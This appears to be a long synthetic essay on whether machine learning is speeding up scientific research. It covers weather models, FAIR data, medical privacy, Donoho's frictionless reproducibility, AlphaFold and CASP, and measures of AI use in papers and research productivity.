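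Weather forecasting has therefore developed quickly, and largely as Hosu predicted. Rasp and colleagues estimate that forecasts used to gain a day of accuracy every ten years. WeatherNext 3 gained about six hours over a model published little more than a year earlier, a gain that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace.

### Formats and metadata

A weather model can't use a temperature without knowing where, when and how somebody measured it. Gholoubi and colleagues write each observation as

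o = (x, t, m, y)

where x is the place, t the time, y the measured value and m the metadata, such as the angle from which a satellite was looking or the air pressure at a balloon's height. *HealDA* (2026), a system that turns raw readings into a grid, also needs to know which satellite, sensor and channel each number came from. During training, OCELOT skips any reading that it is supposed to predict if essential metadata are missing, however accurate the measurement was.

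American agencies report a hurricane's highest average wind over one minute, while some others average over ten minutes. The ten-minute figure can never be higher for the same storm and is usually lower, so a model given both without labels would learn that storms are weaker in some oceans than they really are. Alet and colleagues used the American figures as their standard and fitted a conversion for each of the other agencies.

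Missing values cause similar trouble. ERA5 gives no sea temperature for points on land, whereas ECMWF's operational data have a placeholder number there, which a program that doesn't check for it would treat as a real temperature.

NOAA's readings for OCELOT are in Zarr, a format that splits a huge table into small blocks. A program can fetch one 12-hour window from eleven years of data without loading the rest. This matters because training a model may require reading the archive many times in random order, and most of the training time would be spent loading data if the program had to open whole files.

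The best-known general standard is FAIR, which Mark Wilkinson and colleagues published in 2016. It sets out what a program needs in order to use a dataset without asking anyone for help:

- *Findable*: the dataset has a permanent identifier, a full description and an entry in a searchable index.
- *Accessible*: a program can fetch it through a standard, open method, which may include a login. The description stays available even if the data disappear.
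- *Interoperable*: it uses shared formats and vocabularies, so that a program can combine it with other data.
- *Reusable*: it has a clear licence and a record of where the data came from.

The FAIR principles don't specify a file format or which settings a microscopist has to record. Each field has to agree on these itself, so two datasets can both follow FAIR and still be hard to combine.

In practice, many researchers fail to meet much weaker requirements. Timothy Vines and colleagues (2014) asked for the data behind 516 biology papers that were 2 to 22 years old. The odds that the data still existed fell by 17% with each year of a paper's age, or to about a fortieth over twenty years. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) asked for the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share it on request, and received data for only 122. Neither study measured compliance with FAIR, and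 habits may have improved since. But the two studies strongly support Hosu's complaint that science loses its data, at least outside fields like weather and particle physics, where a central institution runs the archive.

### Medical records

In medicine, the hardest step is getting access to the data. Hosu blamed bad regulation for keeping useful data from the public and wanted hundreds of teams to work on mammograms, but one of his readers raised a privacy objection that is hard to answer.

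Deleting the names isn't enough to protect patients. In a town of 10,000 people, half of them women, with ages spread evenly over 80 years, there are 58,400 possible combinations of sex and date of birth, so about 84% of residents would have a combination that nobody else in town shares. Anyone who knows a neighbour's date of birth could probably find the neighbour's record and read the rest of it.

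Hospitals can replace the date of birth with an age range, but Hosu's plan to use later diagnoses still requires somebody to keep a key that connects each image to a person, to add the diagnosis.

Researchers can train models on such records without publishing them. They can send their programs to a secure computer that holds the records and take away only the results. Or each hospital can train a model on its own patients' data and share only the weights, a method called federated learning. Neither method is perfectly safe, because a model can memorise some of its training examples. The European Union's law on health data, adopted in 2025, requires researchers to work in secure environments and lets people opt out. If many do, the remaining records may be unrepresentative in ways that bias a model.

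These arrangements would give Hosu most of what he wanted, because FAIR data don't have to be public. But the arrangements slow researchers down, and a team without a hospital partner may never get permission. The reader who objected about privacy doubted that these drawbacks matter much. Progress on the board game Go was slow while hundreds of teams worked on it, and sped up sharply when one well-funded team started working on it.

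### The cost of keeping everything

Disk space is rarely the main expense. Suppose a terabyte of storage costs $10 and a mammogram takes up 100 megabytes. Storing one copy of the 37 million mammograms done in the US in a year would then cost $37,000. Linking the images to later diagnoses, getting permission and correcting mistakes would cost far more, because people have to do much of that work.

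Particle physics is the exception. At the same price, storing everything from the CMS detector would cost about $5 million an hour, even if the electronics could read it all out. Such a laboratory has to choose which data to discard, and it can only guess which measurements later researchers will want.

Raw data may also be useless to anyone who wasn't there when it was collected. Hosu admits that stripping away every human category leads to a "philosophical void", since even his long version assumes that we know what a sample is. In practice, a detector's voltages can't be interpreted without its calibration, and a jump in a temperature record might be a heatwave or a new car park beside the thermometer. Gholoubi and colleagues call their approach observation-centred, yet they use quality flags from the data providers and throw out impossible values, such as a dew point above the air temperature.

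It is usually sensible to keep both the raw data and a summary that helps people find the data and check that they have understood them. That takes more work than keeping either alone, and scientists get little credit for it. Hosu asked when anyone had last won a Nobel Prize in medicine for building a good database. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, which learned from a public archive of protein structures that thousands of scientists had spent about fifty years filling.

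## Shared data, shared code and public contests

Before AlphaFold won its makers a Nobel Prize, it won a public contest in which dozens of teams had been trying to predict protein structures for years. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford, argues that shared data, shared code and public contests explain the rapid progress that people mistake for the start of an AI singularity. He thinks research goes much faster when scientists can build on each other's work within minutes. Outsiders see one surprising result after another and imagine that a mysterious power has emerged in the leading laboratories.

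He calls this frictionless reproducibility, and it combines three practices:

- *Shared data*: anyone can download the dataset behind a result.
- *Shared code*: anyone can rerun the whole analysis exactly, and then change it.
- *Public challenges*: researchers compete on one task with one dataset and one scoring rule, and a leaderboard shows who is ahead.

Suppose a team announces a program that labels 80% of test images correctly. A student elsewhere downloads it, reruns it, changes one layer and gets 80.5%. The student posts the new version, and by the next day a dozen other people are trying to improve on it. Each gain is small, but thousands of people can take part and everyone can see which changes worked.

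Older researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember when language research was done by a small community that showed off toy demonstrations. One recalled the performance measure as "Oh my God it does that?" In the mid-1980s, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began to pay for contests with fixed scoring. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA with making such contests the norm in AI.

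### What stalls when one practice is missing

Donoho claims that a field needs all three practices, and gives examples of what happens with only two.

| Missing practice | What researchers can't do | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Agree on what counts as an improvement | Exploratory data analysis |
| Shared code | Build on the winner's method | The Netflix prize |
| Shared data | Try rival methods on the same cases | Clinical research on private records |

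In exploratory analysis, researchers look through a dataset for anything interesting. They may share all their data and code, but nobody knows what would count as a better result. Clinical researchers often publish their methods, but only a few approved people see the patients' data.

In 2009, Netflix paid a $1 million prize to a team that predicted film ratings 10% more accurately than the company's own software. Competitors could keep their code private, but ideas still spread because Netflix made the winners of its yearly interim prizes describe their methods and because leading teams merged.

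Donoho's own history also counts against the need for all three. He credits contests with decades of progress in recognising faces, fingerprints and speech, yet some of DARPA's contests let competitors keep their methods secret. Another of his examples is the Covid vaccine. Virologists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and others had vaccine candidates within days. They had shared data and shared code but no leaderboard. (Most of the following year went on trials, approval and manufacturing, which faster software couldn't remove.)

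The claim that each practice helps is therefore more plausible than the claim that progress stalls unless all of them are in place. Even the link between contests and fast progress is hard to interpret, because fields whose problems are easy to score are more likely to set up contests, and those problems may be easier to make progress on anyway.

Donoho calls the change a singularity, but he means only a noticeable break. Reproducing a result comes to take almost no effort, and a field adopts new methods in almost no time. Suppose each round of research takes eight weeks, three of them spent getting somebody else's work to run. Eliminating those three weeks makes research 1.6 times as fast, after which easier reproduction can save no more time. New contributors can raise the pace further, but their number is limited too. Frictionless reproducibility alone can therefore make research much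 faster, but it cannot produce runaway acceleration.

### Could another method have replaced deep learning?

Most histories of modern AI start with AlexNet, a deep neural network that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Donoho thinks another method could have taken AlexNet's place. After 2012, companies spent billions on deep learning and hired thousands of people to work on it. He argues that other methods would also have improved enormously with the same money and contests. He cites later work in which a more mathematically transparent design matched AlexNet's score.

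Contests helped deep learning win acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning and says the field might have taken many more years to embrace it without a benchmark that everyone understood. Hardware also helped. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), many researchers had thought deep networks impractical to compute, a problem that graphics chips later solved.

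But matching AlexNet years later doesn't show that a rival could have kept improving as deep learning did. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes an argument by Koch and Peterson that contests suited deep learning because adding data and computing power reliably raises its scores. Other methods, including boosting, faded after about 2014. Koch and Peterson see this as a narrowing of the field, and some good ideas may well have been abandoned for lack of attention. The shift also suggests that deep learning had an advantage that money alone couldn't have given to just any competitor. Pretrained networks overtook boosted trees on small tabular datasets, even though boosted trees had been used for years in contests and heavily in industry.

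### Fifty years of protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971, scientists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, which began with seven structures. Journals later required scientists to deposit their structures in order to publish, and by 2020 the archive held about 170,000. Replacing one structure is commonly estimated to cost $100,000, so replacing them all would cost about $17 billion.

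The contest is called CASP and has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have found, or are about to find, but haven't published. Teams predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. The main score is

score = (p₁ + p₂ + p₄ + p₈) / 4

where p₁ is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, p₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 100, the score is 77.5. A score of about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment.

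On the hardest targets, which resemble no known structure, the best team's median score was still about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

This history doesn't fit Donoho's argument well. Researchers had shared data and a rigorous contest for more than twenty years, but progress on the hardest targets was slow. He says CASP followed all three practices rigorously, but it didn't require teams to release their code. The sudden improvement came when a large, well-funded team applied deep learning.

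DeepMind built on earlier research. If two amino acids tend to change together as a protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded shape, so public databases of protein sequences contain clues to structure. Biologists had used this idea in CASP before DeepMind entered.

Computing power was probably not the main reason for DeepMind's win, although Donoho attributes it to "overwhelming computational resources". DeepMind reported in 2020 that it had trained the system for a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics chips, which was modest even then. The figure leaves out failed experiments, but other organisations could have afforded that much computing.

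There is no sensible way to divide the credit into percentages, because AlphaFold needed several of these things at once. It is more useful to ask what would have happened without each one:

- **The archive.** Without measured structures, AlphaFold would have had almost nothing to learn from. It may not have needed all 170,000, though. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues retrained an open copy called OpenFold and found that it still generalised remarkably well from a much smaller set.
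- **The contest.** DeepMind could have tested itself on structures it had held back, but biologists would have had less reason to believe the result. CASP also gave DeepMind a clear target.
- **Shared code.** In 2021, Minkyung Baek and colleagues built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold's accuracy, before DeepMind released its code. They worked from DeepMind's public description of the method.
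- **Deep learning.** Nobody has come close to AlphaFold's 2020 result without it, though few people have had a reason to try since.

The public archive of protein structures therefore looks indispensable. DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code in May 2024, but this held other groups back only temporarily. They produced similar systems within months because they had the paper and the same archive.

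DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since put more than 200 million predicted structures online, roughly a thousand times as many as experimenters had measured. In 2025, the Innovation Growth Lab estimated that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that these were more likely to differ from known ones. The effect is plausible because a good prediction can help an experimenter interpret X-ray data. But laboratories that adopt new software early may already be unusually productive, and a statistical comparison can only partly correct for that.

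### Scale and secrecy

The leading AI companies are harder for Donoho to explain, since they publish little of their data or code and have bought enormous amounts of computing power. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the paper in a 2023 blog post, *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms*, where a reader named computing power, larger datasets and the nature of the problems as the main causes of AI's success. Donoho replied in the comments that contests had delivered progress for decades without "brutal scaling", his term for using ever more hardware on a problem.

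He also thinks that scaling is a terrible bargain. Error falls with computing power C roughly as

error ∝ C^(−a)

and a is close to zero. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a was about 0.05 for language models. Halving the error would then take 2^(1/0.05), or about a million, times as much computing power. Donoho concluded that training costs couldn't grow another hundredfold or thousandfold, and that scaling was unlikely to pay off in the next decade as it had in the last.

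The arithmetic is right, but a small fall in a language model's error can come with a large gain in what it can do, and companies have kept paying for more hardware. If computing power triples every year, as Kwa estimates, it will grow a hundredfold in just over four years. Tadepalli credits better methods with almost half of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The evidence therefore supports neither an explanation based on hardware alone nor Donoho's expectation that scaling would fade.

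On secrecy, Donoho would probably answer that the companies started from public work and can't stay ahead for long. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Meta gave away PyTorch, the software that many laboratories use to build models. Donoho quotes a leaked remark from inside the industry, "we have no moat", and expects outsiders to catch up. His view gained some support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several benchmarks. DeepSeek published the model's weights and described the method, but did not release the training data.

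Recht (2025), in *Metascience of pull requests*, agrees with Donoho that frictionless reproducibility has been the main driver of progress in machine learning, but worries that companies are giving up publishing. Outsiders can learn only a limited amount from a model's weights if they don't know what it was trained on. A reader of Gelman's blog thought Donoho naive to expect openness to prevail, because there is "much power and wealth to be gained" from keeping advances private. Gelman (2024), in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, notes that open code conflicts with commercial aims.

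Outsiders quickly rebuilt AlphaFold 3 because the protein structures and the tests were public. They can't rebuild a leading language model so easily without its training data or the computing power. This suggests that Donoho will be right in fields where outsiders can get the data, tests and computing power they need.

A company can also have frictionless reproducibility internally. If its staff and AI agents can all use the same data, code and scores, they can copy and improve each other's experiments as Donoho describes. They lose the help of outsiders, but they have far more chips than any university. This would explain how Anthropic could double its pace while keeping its methods secret. It would also mean that Donoho was right about what speeds up research, except that the public doesn't have to be able to take part.

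### What other sciences can expect

Donoho predicts that fields with all three practices will speed up and attract money and talent, while the rest become backwaters. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) want to bring contests to physics and engineering. They suggest that these fields have been slow to adopt them because physicists usually start from equations and check them against data, instead of asking which method scores best.

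Kutz and colleagues also show why competitors should not hold the test answers themselves. They trained a small neural network on points from a wavy, rising curve between x = 20 and x = 40, then tested it from 0 to 50. They did this 1,000 times, changing only the random numbers at the start. All the networks fitted the training points well, but their errors on the wider range averaged about 67 and ranged from 29 to 185. A researcher who kept retraining the network and picked the best result could truthfully report an error of 29, even though the method's average error is more than twice that. Kutz and colleagues therefore plan to have a referee hold the answers and to require every team to share its code. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026) proposes a similar contest for models of nuclear reactors, and notes that several scientific benchmarks still let researchers report their own scores.

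Brain research is a less promising case. *Human brain mapping at the singularity* finds rapid growth in shared scans and open software, but few contests. Some contests ask programs to trace nerve fibres in a scan and compare the results with those from dissected tissue. But the tissue methods have errors too, and the best program may depend on the scientific question, so a single winner could be misleading. The essay also cites the neuroscientist Brian Wandell, one of sixteen people whose replies the *Harvard Data Science Review* published with Donoho's paper. He warns that a field used to shared data may stop rewarding the people who invent new ways to measure things. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins, called the Protein Data Bank "kind of a unique database in biology".

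Making research easy to copy can spread bad methods as well. One data scientist on Gelman's blog complained that colleagues choose convenient tools without checking whether they suit the problem, and gave the example of Prophet, a popular forecasting program that does badly in accuracy tests. Donoho replied that this is what happens without a defined task and a score. That is a good answer for forecasting, where predictions can eventually be compared with what happened, but it doesn't help in fields where researchers can't agree on a score.

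Machine learning has not solved the problem in its own research either. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), including Donoho, propose that conferences set aside a track for refutations, because flawed and misleading studies keep getting accepted.

### A rival to self-improvement, or the start of it

One of Donoho's predictions comes close to Good's argument, although he presents his account as an alternative to the AI singularity. Once a program has access to data, code and scores, it can do research by taking a published method, adding a step before or after it or varying its settings, then running the result and keeping whatever scores best. Software was already automating the search for good settings when Donoho wrote. He suggests that the fast progress of the previous decade might approximate a "hard takeoff", slowed by the human work still involved.

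He doesn't expect this to make machines hyper-intelligent. In his view, automated search will quickly extract the value in each idea people supply, and then someone will have to supply another. People would choose the general design of a model, and software would work out the details.

Whether the two accounts conflict therefore depends on who can supply new ideas. If only people can, each idea brings a burst of progress that soon runs out, and the pace of research depends on how often people have new ones. If AI systems can also supply ideas, the practices that Donoho recommends would help them improve themselves, because an agent with access to the data, code and scores can start its next experiment without waiting for anyone. Donoho's limit may still hold for the most important parts of training, where Anthropic's researchers say AI can't contribute much without human help. But AI agents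 already do far more of the company's research than just the automated search for better settings that Donoho had in mind in 2023.

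## Whether research as a whole has sped up

Few scientists have Anthropic's chips or agents, and Hosu's forecast was about science in general. He expected machine learning to speed up research and to become central to it. The second prediction is easier to check, although estimates of the share of papers that use AI range from below 1% to close to 90%, depending on what counts as use.

### How many papers use AI

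The strictest counts include only papers that use AI as a research method. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, trained a language model to recognise such papers from their titles and abstracts. They identified 310,957 among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, a share of 0.75%. That average includes decades when hardly anyone used AI. Over the period, the share grew about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology.

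*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) covers 46 fields up to 2024 and separates papers that use AI to collect or analyse data from papers that only discuss it. This use has grown exponentially since 2015, but mostly within a few topics closely tied to computer science.

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts papers that use or adapt a foundation model, a large general model that other people can build on. In 2024, 38% of papers in linguistics did so, 19% in computer science and 4.3% in engineering. Six of the 23 fields hadn't reached 1%. Researchers also tended to use models that were at least three years old, and in several fields the models were usually five or six years old. These figures fit well with Hosu's belief that scientific institutions adapt slowly. The lag also means papers from 2024 can't show what the models of 2026 do for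 research.

AI has spread much faster as a writing aid. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tracked 379 words that became suddenly more common after ChatGPT appeared. If q is the share of papers that contain a word now, and p is the share that the trend from before ChatGPT would predict, then

share of papers written with AI help ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

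In December 2025, half of the abstracts contained the word "these", while the old trend predicted a third. At least 25% of abstracts must therefore have been written with AI help, even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word. Looking for many such words at once, anywhere in a paper, raises the estimate to 89% of open-access biomedical papers, compared with 19% for all of 2023. This estimate would be too high if people have started to imitate AI prose. It also counts a paper with one AI-polished paragraph the same as a paper drafted entirely by a model. In passages of equal length, signs of AI were twice as common in discussion sections as in methods sections.

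The share of math preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*).

De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, opened every new preprint in two branches of mathematics during one week in September, 152 in all. In 53 (35%), the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and 85 (56%) had no statement about AI. If all the statements are true, between 35% and 91% of the papers used AI for mathematics, depending on how many of the 85 did. Two years earlier, mathematics had been the slowest of seven groups even to use AI for writing. The United Nations University's *Adoption and Detection Overview* reports that only 7.8% of mathematics abstracts showed signs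 of it, compared with 22.5% in computer science.

Some of the jump could come from researchers disclosing their use of AI more often. The Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics asks them to disclose it in full, as The Aperiodical notes, and De Bie reports that the publisher Springer will require statements by the end of the year. In most fields, disclosure has been almost useless as a measure of AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of journals had a policy on AI, usually requiring disclosure, but that AI writing grew just as fast in those journals as in the rest. Of 75,000 papers published since 2023, 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, a low figure that Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) attributes to embarrassment.

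Hosu was therefore right that machine learning would spread through research, but much of the spread has come from language models, which he had dismissed. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints now acknowledge a language model, almost as many as acknowledge a specialised tool such as AlphaFold.

### Twice as many papers in two years

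The preprint server arXiv, used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives these figures and says AI tools are helping to drive the increase. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two.

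On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while the server improves its moderation. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That suggests the high volume doesn't come mainly from a few people who each post dozens of papers, though a team can get around the limit by spreading its submissions among its members.

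Individual researchers seem to write more once they start using AI. In *Science* in December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues compared scientists' output before and after they first appeared to use a language model. Output rose by about a third on arXiv and by more than half on two other servers, which cover biology and the social sciences. To detect AI writing, the team had a model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the two versions, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). The estimates may be too high because the apparent start of AI use will tend to fall in a productive period, since scientists can be identified as AI users only when they post a paper.

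A scientist who goes from writing two papers a year to three may be making 50% more discoveries, or may be spreading the same number of discoveries over more papers.

### What AI does for careers and for the range of topics

Hao and colleagues, who put the share of AI papers at 0.75%, also found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who use it lead their first project after about 7.3 years instead of 8.7.

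Prolific scientists have more opportunities to use AI, so the gap in output between users and non-users doesn't show that AI triples a scientist's output. If AI had no effect and 1% of papers used it at random, someone with 10 papers would have a 10% chance of having used it at least once, and someone with 30 papers a 26% chance. Users would therefore be more prolific on average even though AI hadn't helped them. Hao and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing scientists whose early careers were similar, and users still published more. But the scientists may still have differed in ambition, later funding or the quality of their laboratories, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause.

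Their other main result is that, across science as a whole, AI papers cover a narrower range of subjects than other papers. They gave each paper a position in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how widely samples of papers were spread. The range was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and the difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of some two hundred subfields. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22% less than papers that cite the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers gather around a popular result without building on each other's work.

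The comparison doesn't quite support Hao and colleagues' claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. AI papers can cover a narrower range than other papers without science as a whole becoming narrower. That happens only if the people writing AI papers have given up more unusual subjects to do so. Shared vocabulary could also account for part of the 4.63%, since two abstracts that both mention neural networks may be rated as similar even if one is about rocks and the other about tumours.

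The evidence about why AI papers cluster is better. Scientists' use of AI in a topic was strongly related to how much data was available, and almost unrelated to funding priorities or the topic's earlier impact. Questions that often come with little data, such as how natural phenomena began, may be left behind. Hosu would say that scientists should gather different data. Hao and colleagues more or less agree, and call for AI that extends what scientists can observe and test, instead of only analysing the data they already have.

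### The case that AI could slow science down

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI could leave science worse off. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers has grown exponentially for generations, yet by many measures progress has been flat or has slowed. They conclude that a shortage of papers isn't holding science back, so tools that make papers easier to produce won't help much.

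Another possible explanation for the paradox is that ideas are getting harder to find. If so, progress would have been even slower without the extra papers, and science would need the additional research that AI could provide. The measures of progress are also questionable. In 2023, Michael Park and colleagues reported that papers had become much less "disruptive", meaning less likely to displace the work they build on. Vincent Holst and colleagues later traced much of the decline to old papers whose reference lists were missing from the databases. The history therefore doesn't settle the question, and the case for a slowdown has to rest on the specific ways AI could do harm.

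In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals should demand detailed statements about AI. The essay belongs to a series that starts from the premise that AI has made papers easy to write but not to referee. Suppose reviewers can't tell which papers are good until they have read them closely. The extra papers could then slow a field even if AI also increases the amount of good work.

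| | Papers | Good papers | Papers read closely | Good papers read closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| AI helps only authors | 200 | 48 | 50 | 12 |
| AI also doubles what reviewers can read | 200 | 48 | 100 | 24 |

In the middle row, scientists produce 60% more good papers, but colleagues notice fewer of them. The assumption that reviewers must choose blindly is too pessimistic, but it has become more realistic. Clumsy writing used to be a rough sign of careless work, but Mathijs de Vaan, one of Kusumegi's co-authors, told AIChE that reviewers now face weaker papers that look very good on the surface.

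Some authors haven't read their own papers carefully. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), in 2023 one biomedical paper in 2,828 cited a work that didn't exist, and in the first weeks of 2026 one in 277 did, a tenfold rise. But over 99% of the 2026 papers had no such reference, and *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI-assisted writing isn't simply a sign of poor scholarship.

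Avasthi (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the flood. She argues that arXiv's cap makes the pace of science depend on how much free time volunteer moderators have, when a scientist with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from one question to the next in days. She should hope for the outcome in the bottom row of the table, which requires AI reviewers that can tell good work from bad. Nobody has shown that they can do this reliably outside fields with computer-checked proofs.

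Leakage happens when information about the cases held back for testing gets into the training, which makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, five from each of 200 patients, and a researcher sets aside a random fifth of them for testing. About 99.8% of the test images will have at least one other image from the same patient in the training data. The model can score well by recognising patients it has already seen, and it will do worse on new ones. The shared wells in the Tahoe-100M cell data caused a similar problem.

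Leakage can also come in through the choice of inputs. In one study that Kapoor and Narayanan criticised, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. Their 2023 survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, in which complicated models had seemed to beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

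The survey doesn't give an error rate, because it collected papers in which somebody had already found errors. But leakage is an easy mistake to make, and a leaky model gets a higher score and is easier to publish. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that journals retract papers that use AI more often than other papers, except in computer science and some other physical sciences and engineering. Perhaps people who know the methods well make fewer errors. Fraud, or closer scrutiny of AI papers, could also produce this pattern. Public contests with hidden test answers prevent most leakage, and they would do more good in medicine than in the fields that already hold them.

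Narayanan and Kapoor worry that accurate predictions will let scientists keep a bad theory for longer. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could always improve their forecasts by adding another circle to a planet's path, and a modern fitting program would have done this very well. In *Science Needs Scientists*, Georgescu similarly distinguishes discovering something from understanding it. She follows the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible only to people with the skills to use it. A reader asked why another layer of AI tools couldn't use the theory instead, which is a fair question if the purpose is a vaccine or a better battery.

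Mathematicians disagree about this more sharply, because for many of them understanding is the whole purpose. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, replies to this kind of view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that nobody should keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He says the aim is more public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 031* that Terence Tao has set up a public site where mathematicians can repair the unclear arguments and missing citations in OpenAI's October proofs. People don't yet understand these proofs, but AI can hardly have slowed mathematics by supplying them, because before October people didn't have the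 proofs either. AI would slow the subject, though, if people stopped learning how to understand proofs.

Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, admits that AI for science has produced exaggeration, false claims and outright failures, but says every earlier change on this scale did too. He leads research in the area and says he isn't a neutral observer. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that AI can do damage in several ways at once, but not that the damage outweighs the help, and counting papers can't settle that question.

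### What an acceleration would look like in the data

Economists already have a definition that separates progress from effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020):

research productivity = progress per year / research effort

Research productivity is the progress made per unit of effort. Progress here means something people want for its own sake, such as crops per hectare or years of life saved, and effort means the number of researchers, adjusted for what they cost. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole had been halving about every 13 years. To show that AI has sped up research, someone would have to find that progress per year has risen above its old trend by more than the extra effort can explain, counting the chips that run the AI as well as people and money.

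If AI speeds up research, fields that adopted it early should speed up before the others. The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which randomly chosen laboratories get AI first and the rest wait.

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that a large company had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in randomly chosen waves. According to his paper, those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Leading economists praised the paper and newspapers reported it. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and arXiv withdrew the paper at MIT's request. People on both sides of the argument had wanted to see a clean experiment with a large effect, and hardly anyone outside the company could have checked this one.

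Nobody appears to have measured an acceleration across science as a whole since then, but a few fields have good measurements. Weather forecasts have improved faster than their old trend, and researchers who use AlphaFold submit more new protein structures.

The clearest case is mathematics, because in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute published a fixed list of seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians solved one in the next 25 years. In 2026, AI solved the problem about fluid motion in September, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Seven problems are too few to give a rate, but neither more generous counting nor a sudden increase in the number of mathematicians can explain such a change. Longer lists would give a better measurement. Epoch AI's *AI in math* announces a list of 68 significant problems from Paul Erdős's collection, all open in August 2026,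 which AI systems have to settle within a fixed budget.

Medicine has a consistent count of new drug approvals going back decades, and it shows no acceleration so far. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 59 new drugs in 2018 and 50 in 2024. Most of the drugs approved in 2024 had entered human trials years before ChatGPT existed, so the count isn't evidence that AI has failed in medicine. Because trials take years, a drug that AI helps to discover today is unlikely to appear in the count before the 2030s.
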